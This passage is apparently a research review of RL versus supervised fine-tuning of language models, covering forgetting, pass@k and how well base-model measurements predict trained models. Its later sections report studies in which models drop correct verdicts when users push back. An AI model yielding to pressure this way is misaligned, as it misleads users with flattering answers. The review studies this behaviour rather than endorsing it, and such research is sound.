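Training on the policy's own samples isn't enough to prevent forgetting, as a controlled experiment shows. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students to match the next-token probabilities of 8-billion-parameter teachers. They varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text and held the rest of the training fixed. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.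 Who wrote the text made much less difference, and in a sweep of learning rates on one arithmetic task, students trained on the teacher's text usually forgot slightly less.

This result is evidence against the broader claim that on-policy data prevents forgetting, but it doesn't contradict the explanation in *RL's Razor*. A student that matches a teacher moves towards an outside distribution even when it writes the text itself, whereas in RL the policy supplies the samples and the reward only reweights them.

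Learning rate can't fully explain the gap in forgetting between SFT and RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and RL rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005. These ranges overlap, and RL still caused little forgetting. Lower SFT rates might have narrowed the gap, however. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that choosing SFT settings by new-task score alone can select ones with catastrophic forgetting. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a lower rate reduced forgetting but kept SFT on the model's own answers from reaching its best new-task score, even with more training.

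Forgetting also depends on the source of the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained base model from the same family as Qwen3-32B. The Qwen SFT model even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

### Where the law breaks down

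Some later work builds on the law, including *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which assumes it in a derivation about forgetting. Independent tests give it weaker support. Chen and colleagues measured the same KL, with the starting model as the first argument, on 100 examples per task. The table shows this KL beside the average drop, in percentage points, on tasks the model wasn't trained on. "Own answers" means SFT on the starting model's correct answers, and "70B answers" means SFT on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

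| Starting model | New task | Own answers: drop | KL | 70B answers: drop | KL | GRPO: drop | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Instructions | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Knowledge | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Arithmetic | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Instructions | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
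| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Knowledge | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Arithmetic | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every comparison. But between the two kinds of SFT, the larger KL goes with the larger drop in only two of six cases. Over all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and drop is 0.52, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variance in the drop.

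The figures also show that forgetting does not begin at a fixed KL. Llama moved 70.6 nats on arithmetic under GRPO and forgot nothing, while Qwen moved 3.0 nats on knowledge questions under SFT and lost 14 points on other tasks. Nor does the method with the larger KL always forget more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an RL model that kept more of its earlier ability than an SFT model despite having the larger output KL.

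One reason for such failures is that the law measures KL on the new task, while forgetting happens on other prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that uses the KL on old prompts. If the reward on an old task varies by at most $B$ and responses have at most $H$ tokens, then

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \leq B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

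where $\bar{D}$ is the mean KL per token on the old task, with the old policy first. The bound is loose. For 1,000-token responses, 0.0005 nats per token already permits a change of half the reward range. But it identifies the right prompts to measure. The KL on new prompts can stand in for $\bar{D}$ only when the two tasks are similar, and how much of the change carries over depends on the method, as Huan and colleagues found when they compared RL with SFT.

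Luo and colleagues also tested longer training, by training Qwen3-VL models, which handle both images and text, on five tasks in a row. The 4-billion-parameter model started with an average of 59.5% on 11 outside benchmark scores. After all five tasks, the average was between 50.9% and 53.1% for three RL methods and 44.9% for SFT, so RL still caused forgetting, but less than SFT did. Individual scores moved in both directions under GRPO, with one mathematics score rising from 56.9% to 65.1% and a score for questions about real-world photographs falling from 68.2% to 47.6%.

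A KL penalty on the current task slowed learning without reliably improving retention. Luo and colleagues treat this as evidence against *RL's Razor*. They describe that paper as partly crediting the penalty, but its RL runs with language models didn't use one. The relevant challenge to *RL's Razor* is that small shifts on each task can add up over several tasks.

A sequence of five tasks still differs from one run of thousands of steps. The language-model RL runs in *RL's Razor* made a single pass through their data, and those in *Retaining by Doing* made two. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry experiment with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off, but only for SFT. They say the law's behaviour at frontier scale is unknown.

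Both papers also start from instruct models, so their KLs leave out the distance from the pretrained base. And both measure forgetting mainly by benchmark scores, which can fall because a model has lost an ability or because its habits have changed. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, Chen and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model won 0.0% of chat comparisons against GPT-4, down from 41.6% before training. When trained with RL instead, it won 42.0%. The fall to zero after SFT may mean that the model had started to treat every request as a puzzle.

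*Retaining by Doing* includes two safety datasets among its non-target tasks, but the drop it reports is an average across all those tasks, including knowledge and mathematics. A model could become noticeably more willing to answer harmful requests while that average barely changed.

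## Which base-model measurements predict what the trained model can do?

A model's usual score is the share of problems it solves in one attempt. To find out whether RL has added abilities, researchers also count the problems it can solve in many attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

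A test's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its problems.

### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with the models they started from. The mathematics runs started from pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, and the researchers sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL models solved more problems with only a few samples per problem, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at 128 samples. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern, although most of those runs started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

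The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
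| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Both trends can occur in the same run because the two scores depend on different problems. Suppose RL raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. In 256 attempts, a model almost always solves a problem at a 2% success rate per attempt, but at 0.1% it solves the problem less than a quarter of the time.

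The evidence that RL adds little to pass@k at large k is stronger than the evidence that RL always lowers it. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, most pass@256 scores were within about a point of the base model's. One algorithm, Reinforce++, scored slightly above the base model on all three problem sets. A clear drop appeared only with longer training.

Lower randomness explains part of why the RL model falls behind the base model on pass@k. Raising the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved pass@k slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Dropping a rare solution adds so little to the KL divergence that a penalty can't be relied on to prevent it.

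With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore don't account for most of the base model's successes, though the samples are small.

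### Were the trained model's answers already likely?

Yue and colleagues also listed which AIME 2024 problems each 7-billion-parameter model could solve. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23. In a block of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

They then took two AIME problems, sampled 16 answers to each from both models, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The perplexities of the RL model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the RL model's answers were at least as predictable to the base model as its own typical answers. The researchers conclude that the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution.

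The check would not support a conclusion this strong even if it had used more than two problems, because perplexity averages over tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model assigns a probability of 0.1%, that token adds 6.9 nats to the total but raises perplexity by only 0.7%. The solution could therefore have low perplexity even though the base model would almost never generate it. This could realistically happen, since RL concentrates its changes on a small share of tokens.

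Almost any text "exists" in a model's distribution. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every token, and therefore every finite response, some probability. The useful question is whether a correct answer is common enough to turn up in a realistic number of attempts.

### Problems gained and lost

Two models can have the same pass@k but solve different problems, so Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per problem on mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles, then sorted the problems by whether the trained model, the starting model, both or neither ever succeeded. The first six rows of the table combine mathematics with programming, science, logic and factual questions. The last row covers only mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem.

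| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

After training, every model had lost more solvable problems than it had gained, but most could still solve at least 93% of the problems they could solve before. The problems a model solves before training are therefore a very good guide to the ones it solves afterward, at least with thousands of attempts.

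Some of the turnover in solved problems is due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in every 8,192 attempts on average, a test of 8,192 attempts has a 63% chance of including at least one success, so two tests of the same model would disagree about that problem almost half the time. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 3.6 times as many problems as it gained.

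That ratio reflects how many more problems the starting model had to lose than to gain, since it had solved 2,563 and failed on 841. After RL, the model no longer solved 6.8% of the problems it had solved before, but it could solve 5.7% of those it had failed. An unsolved problem was therefore nearly as likely to be gained as a solved one was to be lost.

ProRL started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the table doesn't show how much that earlier stage added, which may be a lot. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs beat its base at every k. Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage for SFT when they compared it with RL on the same base and dataset. On Minerva, the model trained by RL with DAPO beat the SFT model with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9%, the base 63.2% and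 the DAPO model 55.2%.

### When RL does expand what a model can solve

ProRL is Nvidia's attempt to keep RL productive over a very long run, using a KL penalty and reference resets. Its developers argue that RL can substantially expand reasoning in areas where the base model was poorly trained. Counts from Wu and colleagues, several of whom helped develop ProRL, give this some support, since 39 of the 48 problems that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested.

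On some other tasks, ProRL made single-attempt accuracy much higher without expanding the set of problems the model could solve. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both the base model and the ProRL model solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle that involves counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored higher than the base model with one attempt (28% against 4%) but lower with 1,024 (30% against 40%).

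More training doesn't reliably produce more expansion. Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run on the same small distilled model and tested its checkpoints with 256 attempts per problem. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of olympiad problems gained fell from 13 to 5 and the number lost rose from 22 to 61.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, report a clearer case of expansion. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and ran RL from checkpoints saved along the way. From the checkpoint at only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they applied SFT before RL, SFT produced the large gain in pass@32, while RL raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32.

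Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing seen in other studies comes from the SFT stage before RL. They suggest that SFT has already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, which leaves little to discover through RL. But the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had no separate SFT stage, and their base models still overtook them. SFT therefore can't be the only cause, unless worked solutions in the Qwen models' pretraining data had much the same effect.

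The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because Bansal and colleagues measured pass@k only up to k = 32. Suppose a weak checkpoint solves each problem in 0.5% of attempts and RL raises the rate to 5%. Pass@32 rises from 15% to 81%, even though the checkpoint could already solve almost all the problems if given 1,000 attempts at each. A rise in pass@32 can therefore be the same amplification that other studies call sharpening, but in a model whose correct answers were much rarer to begin with.

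On the harder MATH problems, RL applied directly to the 1-billion-parameter checkpoints remained worse than SFT followed by RL. Pretraining on another 10 billion tokens of mathematical text narrowed the gap, but using a 4-billion-parameter model did not.

### Why very rare solutions are out of reach

If a base model produces a solution once in a million samples, making that solution certain takes only 13.8 nats of KL divergence, but finding it by sampling takes a million attempts on average. The expected number of attempts grows in proportion to the solution's rarity, while the KL grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. When RL rewards only finished answers, this creates a base-model barrier that can stop learning long before any limit on KL does.

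When GRPO samples groups of 16 answers, a problem the model solves 10% of the time produces at least one success to learn from in 81% of groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups contain a success, and at one in a million, about one group in 62,500 does.

Long solutions are harder to learn through reinforcement learning. If a solution requires 20 correct decisions and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training rewards only the final answer, it gets no signal until the model makes all 20 decisions correctly in the same attempt. Rewarding each decision would let training establish them one at a time, in about 40 tries total.

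Training on easier problems changes weights that the model also uses on hard ones. This can raise the success rate on a hard problem from one in a million to one in a thousand, at which point sampling starts to find correct solutions. A base model's success rate on a hard problem therefore doesn't fully determine whether the model will eventually learn to solve it through RL.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes predicting what the trained model can do from how often the base model produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts and how reliably it performs each component skill on its own. If both are high, RL should amplify existing solutions, with large gains in pass@1 and little change in pass@k at large k. If the model has the skills but almost never produces a complete solution, the bottleneck is combining them. If it lacks the skills too, it probably needs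 more supervised training before RL can help. A model that solves the task but fails the skill tests may be using another method or a shortcut, so Qu treats that result as a reason to check the tests.

The middle case is the hardest to predict. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models had learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately, and RL then taught them to compute $f(g(x))$. Qu tested three small language models on similar synthetic tasks. Some checkpoints performed every component skill reliably but didn't improve with RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, the models occasionally produced complete solutions, and RL then brought substantial gains. On these tasks, a nonzero rate of complete solutions predicted RL's success better than mastery of the component skills did.

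### Predicting a model's overall score

Base pass@k also helps predict the trained model's average score over a whole test. Bansal and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's pass@k before RL against its pass@k after RL, and found that checkpoints that scored higher before RL generally scored higher afterward. They don't give a correlation coefficient.

Some of this relationship would exist even if RL added the same amount to every checkpoint's score, because checkpoints that started ahead would still finish ahead. The gain from RL is harder to predict than the final score. On MATH, the 4-billion-parameter model started and finished higher than the 1-billion-parameter one but gained no more. The small model trained on more mathematical text gained much more than either.

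At the earliest checkpoints, no measurement of the base model can fully predict the result of RL, because the result also depends on the random seed. Two RL runs from the same 4-billion-token checkpoint, differing only in seed, had nearly identical training rewards, but one improved greatly on GSM8K while the other barely improved its pass@1 and lowered its pass@32. This sensitivity to the seed had disappeared by 10 billion tokens. Bansal and colleagues report the favourable seeds in their main results.

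For runs that include SFT, the score after SFT can be misleading. Qu, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that models with higher scores after SFT sometimes finished lower after RL. Pass@k at large k and loss on held-out examples predicted performance after RL much better than the SFT score did.

Pass@k needs answers that a program can check, which open-ended tasks such as medical advice don't offer. A base model may also be unable to follow the instructions well enough to be tested. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, avoid both problems by asking the base model to recognize a good response instead of writing one. Their method, RuDE, works as follows:

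1. Gemini 3 Pro writes a response and revises it until GPT-4.1 confirms that it meets every item on a task-specific list of criteria.
2. Gemini 3 Pro writes a second response of similar length that breaks a chosen few of the criteria and meets the rest.
3. The base model sees the two responses as options A and B, after two worked examples, and the researchers record whether it assigns a higher probability to the better one.

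Li and colleagues scored each base model by its accuracy on these pairs, then compared that score with the performance of the model's instruction-tuned version on the corresponding benchmark. On AdvancedIF, which tests complex instructions, the correlation was 0.91, so the base score accounted for about 83% of the variance in performance between models. By contrast, accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with later performance on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

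The models ranged from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and their post-training differed between developers. A developer that pretrains well may also post-train well, so some of the 0.91 correlation may reflect developers' overall skill. RuDE also predicted that Qwen3-4B-Base had more potential than the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The smaller model did finish ahead after RL, though a single pair is limited evidence. A high correlation across such different models also doesn't show that RuDE can choose between two similar checkpoints from one pretraining run.

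### Predicting gains on single problems

Predictions for individual problems are much weaker. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) measured the difference using 18 post-trained versions of two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most were public RL checkpoints from different groups. He tested them on competition mathematics, concentrating on problems that the starting model solved at least once but in fewer than about 10% of attempts, and measured each problem's gain in pass rate.

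A weak correlation could mean that the predictor is poor or that the gains are mostly random. To tell these apart, Duan repeatedly split the runs into two halves, averaged the gains within each half and correlated the two sets of averages. He used these correlations to estimate the reliability $R$ of the average over all runs. A measurement taken in advance can be expected to correlate with that average by at most $\sqrt{R}$, and one with correlation $\rho$ captures a fraction $\rho^2/R$ of the predictable variance.

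The ceiling was about 0.9 for both models, so largely the same rarely solved problems improve across independent runs. The table shows how close the measurements came to this ceiling on the problems for which a larger model had supplied a correct solution.

| Measurement before training | Correlation with gain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Correlation with gain, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
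| Starting model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average log-probability per token of a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Log-probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Log-probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Pass rate of a larger model | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All measurements combined (linear model) | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The best measurements captured 30% of the predictable variance for one model and 24% for the other. The starting model's pass rate, which developers often use to select training problems, captured only about 4% and 10%, respectively. For the distilled model, the probability of the least likely token predicted results much better than the average token probability, as one would expect if a single improbable step can block a solution.

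A problem's subject and form supply little of the missing information. Duan had a language model label each problem for topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and other features, and these labels together captured 2% of the predictable variance. Models also differ in which problems they improve on. On problems that both starting models could sometimes solve, their average gains correlated at only 0.25.

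Final accuracy is easier to predict than gain because it includes the accuracy the model already had. The advance measurements captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variance in final accuracy, about twice their share for gains. For the distilled model, Duan also compared problems across the whole range of difficulty:

| Starting pass rate | Problems | Correlation with final accuracy | Correlation with gain |
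|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to about 10% | 156 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| About 10% to 50% | 192 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Above 50%, below 100% | 543 | 0.90 | −0.79 |

For problems that the starting model usually solves, its pass rate predicts both the final pass rate and the change from training well, largely because a problem at 95% has little room to improve. Below 50%, the starting pass rate somewhat predicts the final pass rate but barely predicts the change. The table excludes problems with no observed success, and the starting pass rate gives the same prediction for all of them.

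The best predictor Duan found for a run's gains was the gains of an existing checkpoint from a different family. Its correlation was 0.52 for the distilled model, against 0.36 for the best measurement of the starting model. For Qwen2.5-Math, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.17. Some of this advantage arose because Duan calculated both sets of gains by subtracting the same estimate of the starting pass rate, so they shared its errors. The advantage shrank with separate estimates, which gave correlations of 0.37 against 0.28 for the distilled model and 0.28 against 0.16 for Qwen2.5-Math.

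Pooling seven other runs of the distilled model gave a correlation of 0.67, only slightly above the 0.66 from pooling four, so part of what each run fixes seems to be specific to that run. The method also requires someone to have already post-trained the same model, so a developer with a new base model has to rely on the weaker measurements until the first RL run is finished.

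## Which base-model measurements predict the trained model's dispositions?

A base model's pass rates are informative about which problems its trained version will solve. For dispositions, such as agreeing with the user or refusing a request, we also have to specify what the base measurement should predict. It could be the rank order of several models, the average level of a behaviour in one model, or the particular prompts on which the behaviour appears (the item pattern).

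Suppose two base models give in to a user's opinion on 20% and 40% of questions, and their trained versions give in on 5% and 10%. The base measurements correctly predict which trained model gives in more often, but they overstate both rates fourfold. Or suppose a model gives in on 40% of questions both before and after training, but on different questions. An auditor who used the base model to decide which questions to examine would then choose the wrong ones, even though the overall rate hadn't changed.

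### Measuring how models yield

The most detailed evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to yield to a user who states an opinion or objects without offering new evidence. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked it across 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints come from 30 lineages, each running from early pretraining to one released model.

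Each trial starts with a short first-person story. In one, the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the act was morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict without giving a view (for example, "Are you sure?"), or says something neutral. The researchers then ask for the verdict again and compare the model's probabilities for the two verdict words.

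The neutral reply matters because models also change their answers without pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Huang and Cai therefore define capitulation as the extra probability of abandoning the verdict when the user opposes it:

$$\text{capitulation} = \Pr(\text{flip} \mid \text{opposing opinion}) - \Pr(\text{flip} \mid \text{neutral reply})$$

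For the finished Olmo 3 7B base model, this was 0.54. They also measured deference, which is movement towards whichever verdict the user states, whether or not it contradicts the assistant. The main test used 240 moral stories, and they also tested selected checkpoints on 240 true-or-false factual claims.

### The average level

In most of the lineages, sycophancy was present before post-training, although researchers usually attribute it to post-training because that stage rewards agreement. Olmo 3 7B's capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first public checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B was an exception, with capitulation rising from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 after SFT and 0.30 at release.

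Across 29 lineages, capitulation changed by a median of 0.11, up or down, between the base and released models. The base level is therefore a fair first guess at the released level for a model that already capitulates a lot. For a model that starts at 0.10, a change of that size could double capitulation or eliminate it.

Whether base models yield also depends on the definition of yielding. Huang and Cai cite an anonymous 2026 study in which post-trained models gave up their own correct answers after a bare challenge, but base models largely didn't.

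The capitulation scores for factual claims show how much the level of capitulation depends on the training route and the prompt layout. "Role tags" are plain speaker labels that a base model can read, and the chat template is the developer's markup for the released assistant.

| Base | Released model | Role tags: base | Role tags: released | Chat template: base | Chat template: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
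| Olmo 3 7B | Instruct | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Think | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Instruct | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Think | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's Instruct | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hermes 3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Tülu 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
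| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta's Instruct | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hermes 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The correlation between base and released levels, calculated from these rows, is about 0.7 with role tags and about 0.2 with chat templates. Ten models from four bases are too few to establish either figure, but the gap is a reason not to rely on one prompt layout.

Training can shift the same disposition in opposite directions on different subjects. With role tags, the Olmo 3 7B Instruct route lowered capitulation on the moral stories but raised it on the factual claims.

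### The questions on which a model yields

Models trained from the same base can have quite different weaknesses. In the cookie story, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3 8B's chance of abandoning its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's Instruct model, which comes from the same Llama base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

A simple correlation between two models' responses to pressure would overstate how much they share, since some questions have unstable answers even when nobody pushes. Huang and Cai's prediction score removes this part:

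1. For each question, they record how a source checkpoint answers without pressure. This gives 16 numbers, covering both planted verdicts, both orders of the answer options, two kinds of unpressured prompt and two scales.
2. A linear model uses these numbers to predict how strongly pressure affects the released model on questions left out of the fitting.
3. They add the source checkpoint's own response to pressure on each question and predict again.
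4. The score is the share of the remaining squared error that the extra information removes.

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with the pressure response added}}{\text{squared error from unpressured answers alone}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction. A score of 0 means that adding the source's response to pressure predicts no better than its unpressured answers alone, and a negative score means that adding it makes the prediction worse. If predicting from the unpressured answers leaves a squared error of 100 and adding the response to pressure lowers it to 91, the score is 0.09.

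The table shows how well four kinds of source predicted the released models' responses to an opposing opinion on the moral stories when the prompts included role tags. A sibling is a model trained from the same base model in a different way.

| Released model | Base | Its own SFT checkpoint | Its own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
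| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Across 29 lineages, the base models' median score was 0.03 and the highest was 0.31. SFT usually established part of the final pattern, and DPO established most of it. RL after DPO changed it little, except in OLMo 2 32B, where most of the pattern formed during RL. The model that RL starts from therefore usually predicts very well where the released model will yield, while the pretrained base predicts it very poorly.

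Despite these low scores, the base model is useful for prediction, because the questions on which it is undecided are informative about the trained model. Its reaction to pressure adds little. On the three routes for which Huang and Cai separated the components, the answers pretraining checkpoints gave without pressure could explain 30% to 45% of the variation in the released model's response to pressure. If those answers explain 40% and the base model's own response to pressure has a score of 0.09, adding that response explains 9% of the remaining 60%, which raises the total to about 45%.

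The base model's internal activations improve the prediction somewhat further. Adding them to a linear model that used the unpressured answers removed 7% of the remaining error for the Olmo 3 7B models and 17% to 18% for the 32B models. Activations from unrelated model families also reduced the error, by up to about 11% once the most extreme were excluded, so some of this information is about the questions rather than the model's lineage.

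An auditor's choice of source model matters a great deal. Huang and Cai identified the fifth of questions on which pressure affected Tülu 3 70B most. A list of the same length drawn from its DPO checkpoint contained 90% of those questions, compared with 50% for a list from a sibling model and 20% expected by chance.

### When RL starts from the base

The base model predicts the item pattern very well for some of the RL-Zero models, which are Olmo 3 variants that Ettinger and colleagues trained by RL directly from the base. The scores below cover the moral stories and pool the responses to all 13 lines of pressure, so they differ slightly from those in the previous table.

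| Released Olmo 3 7B model | Base, role tags | Base, chat template | Best sibling, role tags | Best sibling, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| RL-Zero, code | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| RL-Zero, general | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
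| Instruct (SFT, DPO and RL) | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Think (SFT, DPO and RL) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

With role tags, the base model predicts the mathematics model's behavior far better than it predicts the Instruct model's, although both come from the same weights. Whether post-training erases the base's pattern of yielding depends on which stages the model goes through and what they reward.

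The order of the RL-Zero scores fits the earlier argument that a reward unrelated to a behaviour need not change it. Following instructions is more closely related to deference than mathematics is, because following instructions and deferring both involve giving weight to what the user has said. The sibling scores give this some support, because the mixed and instruction-following models predict each other better than the base model predicts either, which suggests that their training moved them in a shared direction.

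Huang and Cai measured prediction but not how far each run moved from the base model, and the instruction-following run may have moved further. It is unclear whether anyone has published KL divergences between the RL-Zero checkpoints and their base. The KL curve in the *Olmo 3* paper is for the 7B reasoner, whose RL stage came after SFT and DPO. Without KL divergences measured on these moral prompts, we can't tell whether the content of the reward or the size of the change explains the difference between 0.94 and 0.33.

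The comparison with Instruct and Think is also uneven. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the SFT stages of those models used more than 2 million examples each, while the RL-Zero runs used about 105,000 prompts each. A small SFT run on mathematics might also leave the pattern of yielding intact, but the study did not include one as a control.

Indirect evidence suggests that the RL-Zero models stayed close to their base outside the rewarded tasks. In creative writing, which none of the runs rewarded, they kept almost all of the base's response diversity. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. Think also lost 78% of the base's diversity in PRISM, a set of conversations on contested topics, so SFT and DPO changed much besides the model's competence.

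*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for the internal activations of *SimpleRL-Zoo* models, which were also trained by RL alone. In a preliminary comparison on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, the RL models' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their bases, where 1 means the same direction. For distilled models, the range was 0.79 to 0.96. A classifier trained on the bases' activations worked almost as well on the RL models as on the bases.

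The paper doesn't count this as evidence that such classifiers still work after RL, because the model had barely changed. The same reservation applies to the score of 0.94. The base may predict the mathematics model so well because the two hardly differ.

#### Prompt layout and the first words of a reply

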